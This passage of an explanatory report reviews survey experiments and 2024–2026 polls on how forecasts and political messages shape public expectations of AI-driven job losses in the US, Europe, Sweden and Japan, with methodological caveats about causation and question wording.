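Aoki and colleagues did not ask people how worried they were; their closest question was about demand for the respondent's own job. Americans who raised their estimate of job replacement, particularly those with more education, expected weaker demand in the short term. In Japan, the main response was a greater willingness to use generative AI at work.

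### Changing the message

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, and a control group read none. The comparison did not involve dates or numbers. The pessimistic politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they probably read it more carefully than most people read the news.

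Immediately afterwards, Battiston and colleagues asked whether politicians should intervene, and why. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers relative to the control group, in which 64% wanted intervention.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
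| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

These effects are clearer than any that Menon and Zhang reported for forecast dates. Some of the increase in mentions of job losses may come from people repeating what they had just read. But a politician's statement, unlike a forecast, includes a promise to act, which may explain why it affected opinions about policy.

The statements did not make people significantly more likely to expect to lose their own jobs to technology within five years. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people worry mainly about society, not themselves. The effect on policy opinions had disappeared a couple of months later, when 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey. A sample that size could miss an effect that had shrunk by half, but would be unlikely to miss one still at full strength.

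The 2024 experiments and the 2018 one can now be compared by what the researchers changed:

| Experiment | Date | Size of the loss | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Varied: 10, 20 or 50 years, or none | Not given | No significant difference between periods |
| Menon and Zhang, 2024 | Varied: 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Not varied | Any forecast raised concern, but nearer dates generally did not raise it further |
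| Aoki and colleagues, 2024 | Left out | Varied: 14% or 47% | Small changes in expected job replacement |
| Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | Not varied | Not varied | The message changed policy opinions for a short time |

None of these experiments varied both the date and the size of the loss. The best-known warnings from company leaders combine the two, such as the loss of half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Readers might react little to an early date when the loss is vague but strongly when it is large. Researchers could test the combination by giving each of four groups a different forecast, with either 5% or 50% of jobs lost by either 2030 or 2060.

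### When people expect job losses

Some surveys have asked people for their own dates. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of a random sample of Swedish adults, conducted between June and October 2024. About 25% of those invited answered, or 1,026 people. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to "a very large increase in unemployment", and those who said yes chose when. A separate question covered computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people.

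| Expected date | Very large rise in unemployment | AI does all jobs as well as people |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 6 to 10 years | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| 11 to 20 years | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| More than 20 years | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Never | 59.1% | 71.6% |

Most Swedes did not expect a very large rise in unemployment, but about two thirds of those who did (27.8 of 40.9 percentage points) expected it within ten years, by 2034. More people expected such a rise than expected machines that could do every job. These views are consistent, because unemployment could rise sharply long before AI can do every job.

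Respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance of mass unemployment would probably have answered "will not" and been counted as "never". The average Swede may therefore have been more concerned than the table suggests.

The Swedish answers don't fit well with the idea that 2060 is the most credible year for job loss. Few Swedes expected mass unemployment after more than 20 years, and more than four times as many expected it within five. If Americans thought the same way, they should have found the 2030 forecast the most believable. But the questions described different events, and the Swedes who answered "never" may also have found a distant date easier to accept than a near one.

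Fors Connolly and colleagues found that older people tended to expect the rise in unemployment slightly sooner, while people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI had no clear connection with the date they expected. The researchers did not ask how worried people were, so the survey can't show whether those who expected job losses sooner were more worried.

The American and Japanese workers in Aoki and colleagues' survey expected faster change. Before they read any estimate, the median respondent thought that generative AI would replace 10% of current jobs within one year, 20% within five and 30% within ten. The one-year period ended in mid-2025, and American unemployment was only 4.2% a year later. The one-year forecast therefore looks much too high, unless most people whose jobs AI replaced quickly found others.

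### The 2026 polls

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI and jobs. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults, and 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to The Indian Express' *AI optimism fades among youth, new research reveals* (2026). That was up from 64% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2025). The share rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, and by five points to 63% among those aged 65 and over. Americans were the third most pessimistic in Pew's international comparison, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

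Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

Fewer people fear for their own jobs than expect AI to cause job losses in general. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 29% of college graduates worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up from 25% a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026). More than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 had the same worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Battiston and colleagues' statements also changed readers' opinions about society more than their fears about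 their own jobs.

The polls can't show whether the many dated warnings that company leaders published between 2024 and 2026 caused the rise in worry, because much else changed in that period. AI became more capable, and more people used it at work. Companies slowed their hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and pessimism rose most among the young. Companies also announced layoffs that they attributed to AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said chief executives were using AI as an excuse for layoffs in the first half of 2026 (TechRadar, 2026), but people who read about a layoff may worry whether or not the company's explanation is true.

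The timing doesn't clearly link the worry to the warnings either. In Gallup's surveys, fear of obsolescence among college graduates rose most steeply between 2021 and 2023, from 8% to 20%, before the best-known warnings and around the release of ChatGPT. On a broader question, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The later survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so concern may not have changed, despite many forecasts of mass unemployment that year. The forecasts may still have increased concern if other news reduced it by as much.

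Worry about job loss can also affect how many forecasts people see. Newspapers may print more warnings because their readers are already anxious, and anxious people may seek them out. If a pollster found that people who had heard Amodei's forecast were more worried than people who hadn't, the pollster would not know whether the worry or the forecast came first. Menon and Zhang avoided this problem by deciding at random who read which forecast.

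A change in answers to a repeated question can be misleading if the question or the survey method also changes. Zhang and Dafoe compared their 2018 results with eight surveys by the US National Science Foundation between 1983 and 2003. The share of people who thought new technology would create more jobs than it eliminated had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, and the share who answered "don't know" had risen by 18. But the earlier surveys asked about "computers and factory automation" by telephone, while Zhang and Dafoe asked about "automation and AI" online, where people may be more willing to say they don't know. Pew's question has a smaller problem of the same kind, because "the next 20 years" runs to 2044 for people who answered in 2024 and to 2046 for those who answered in 2026.
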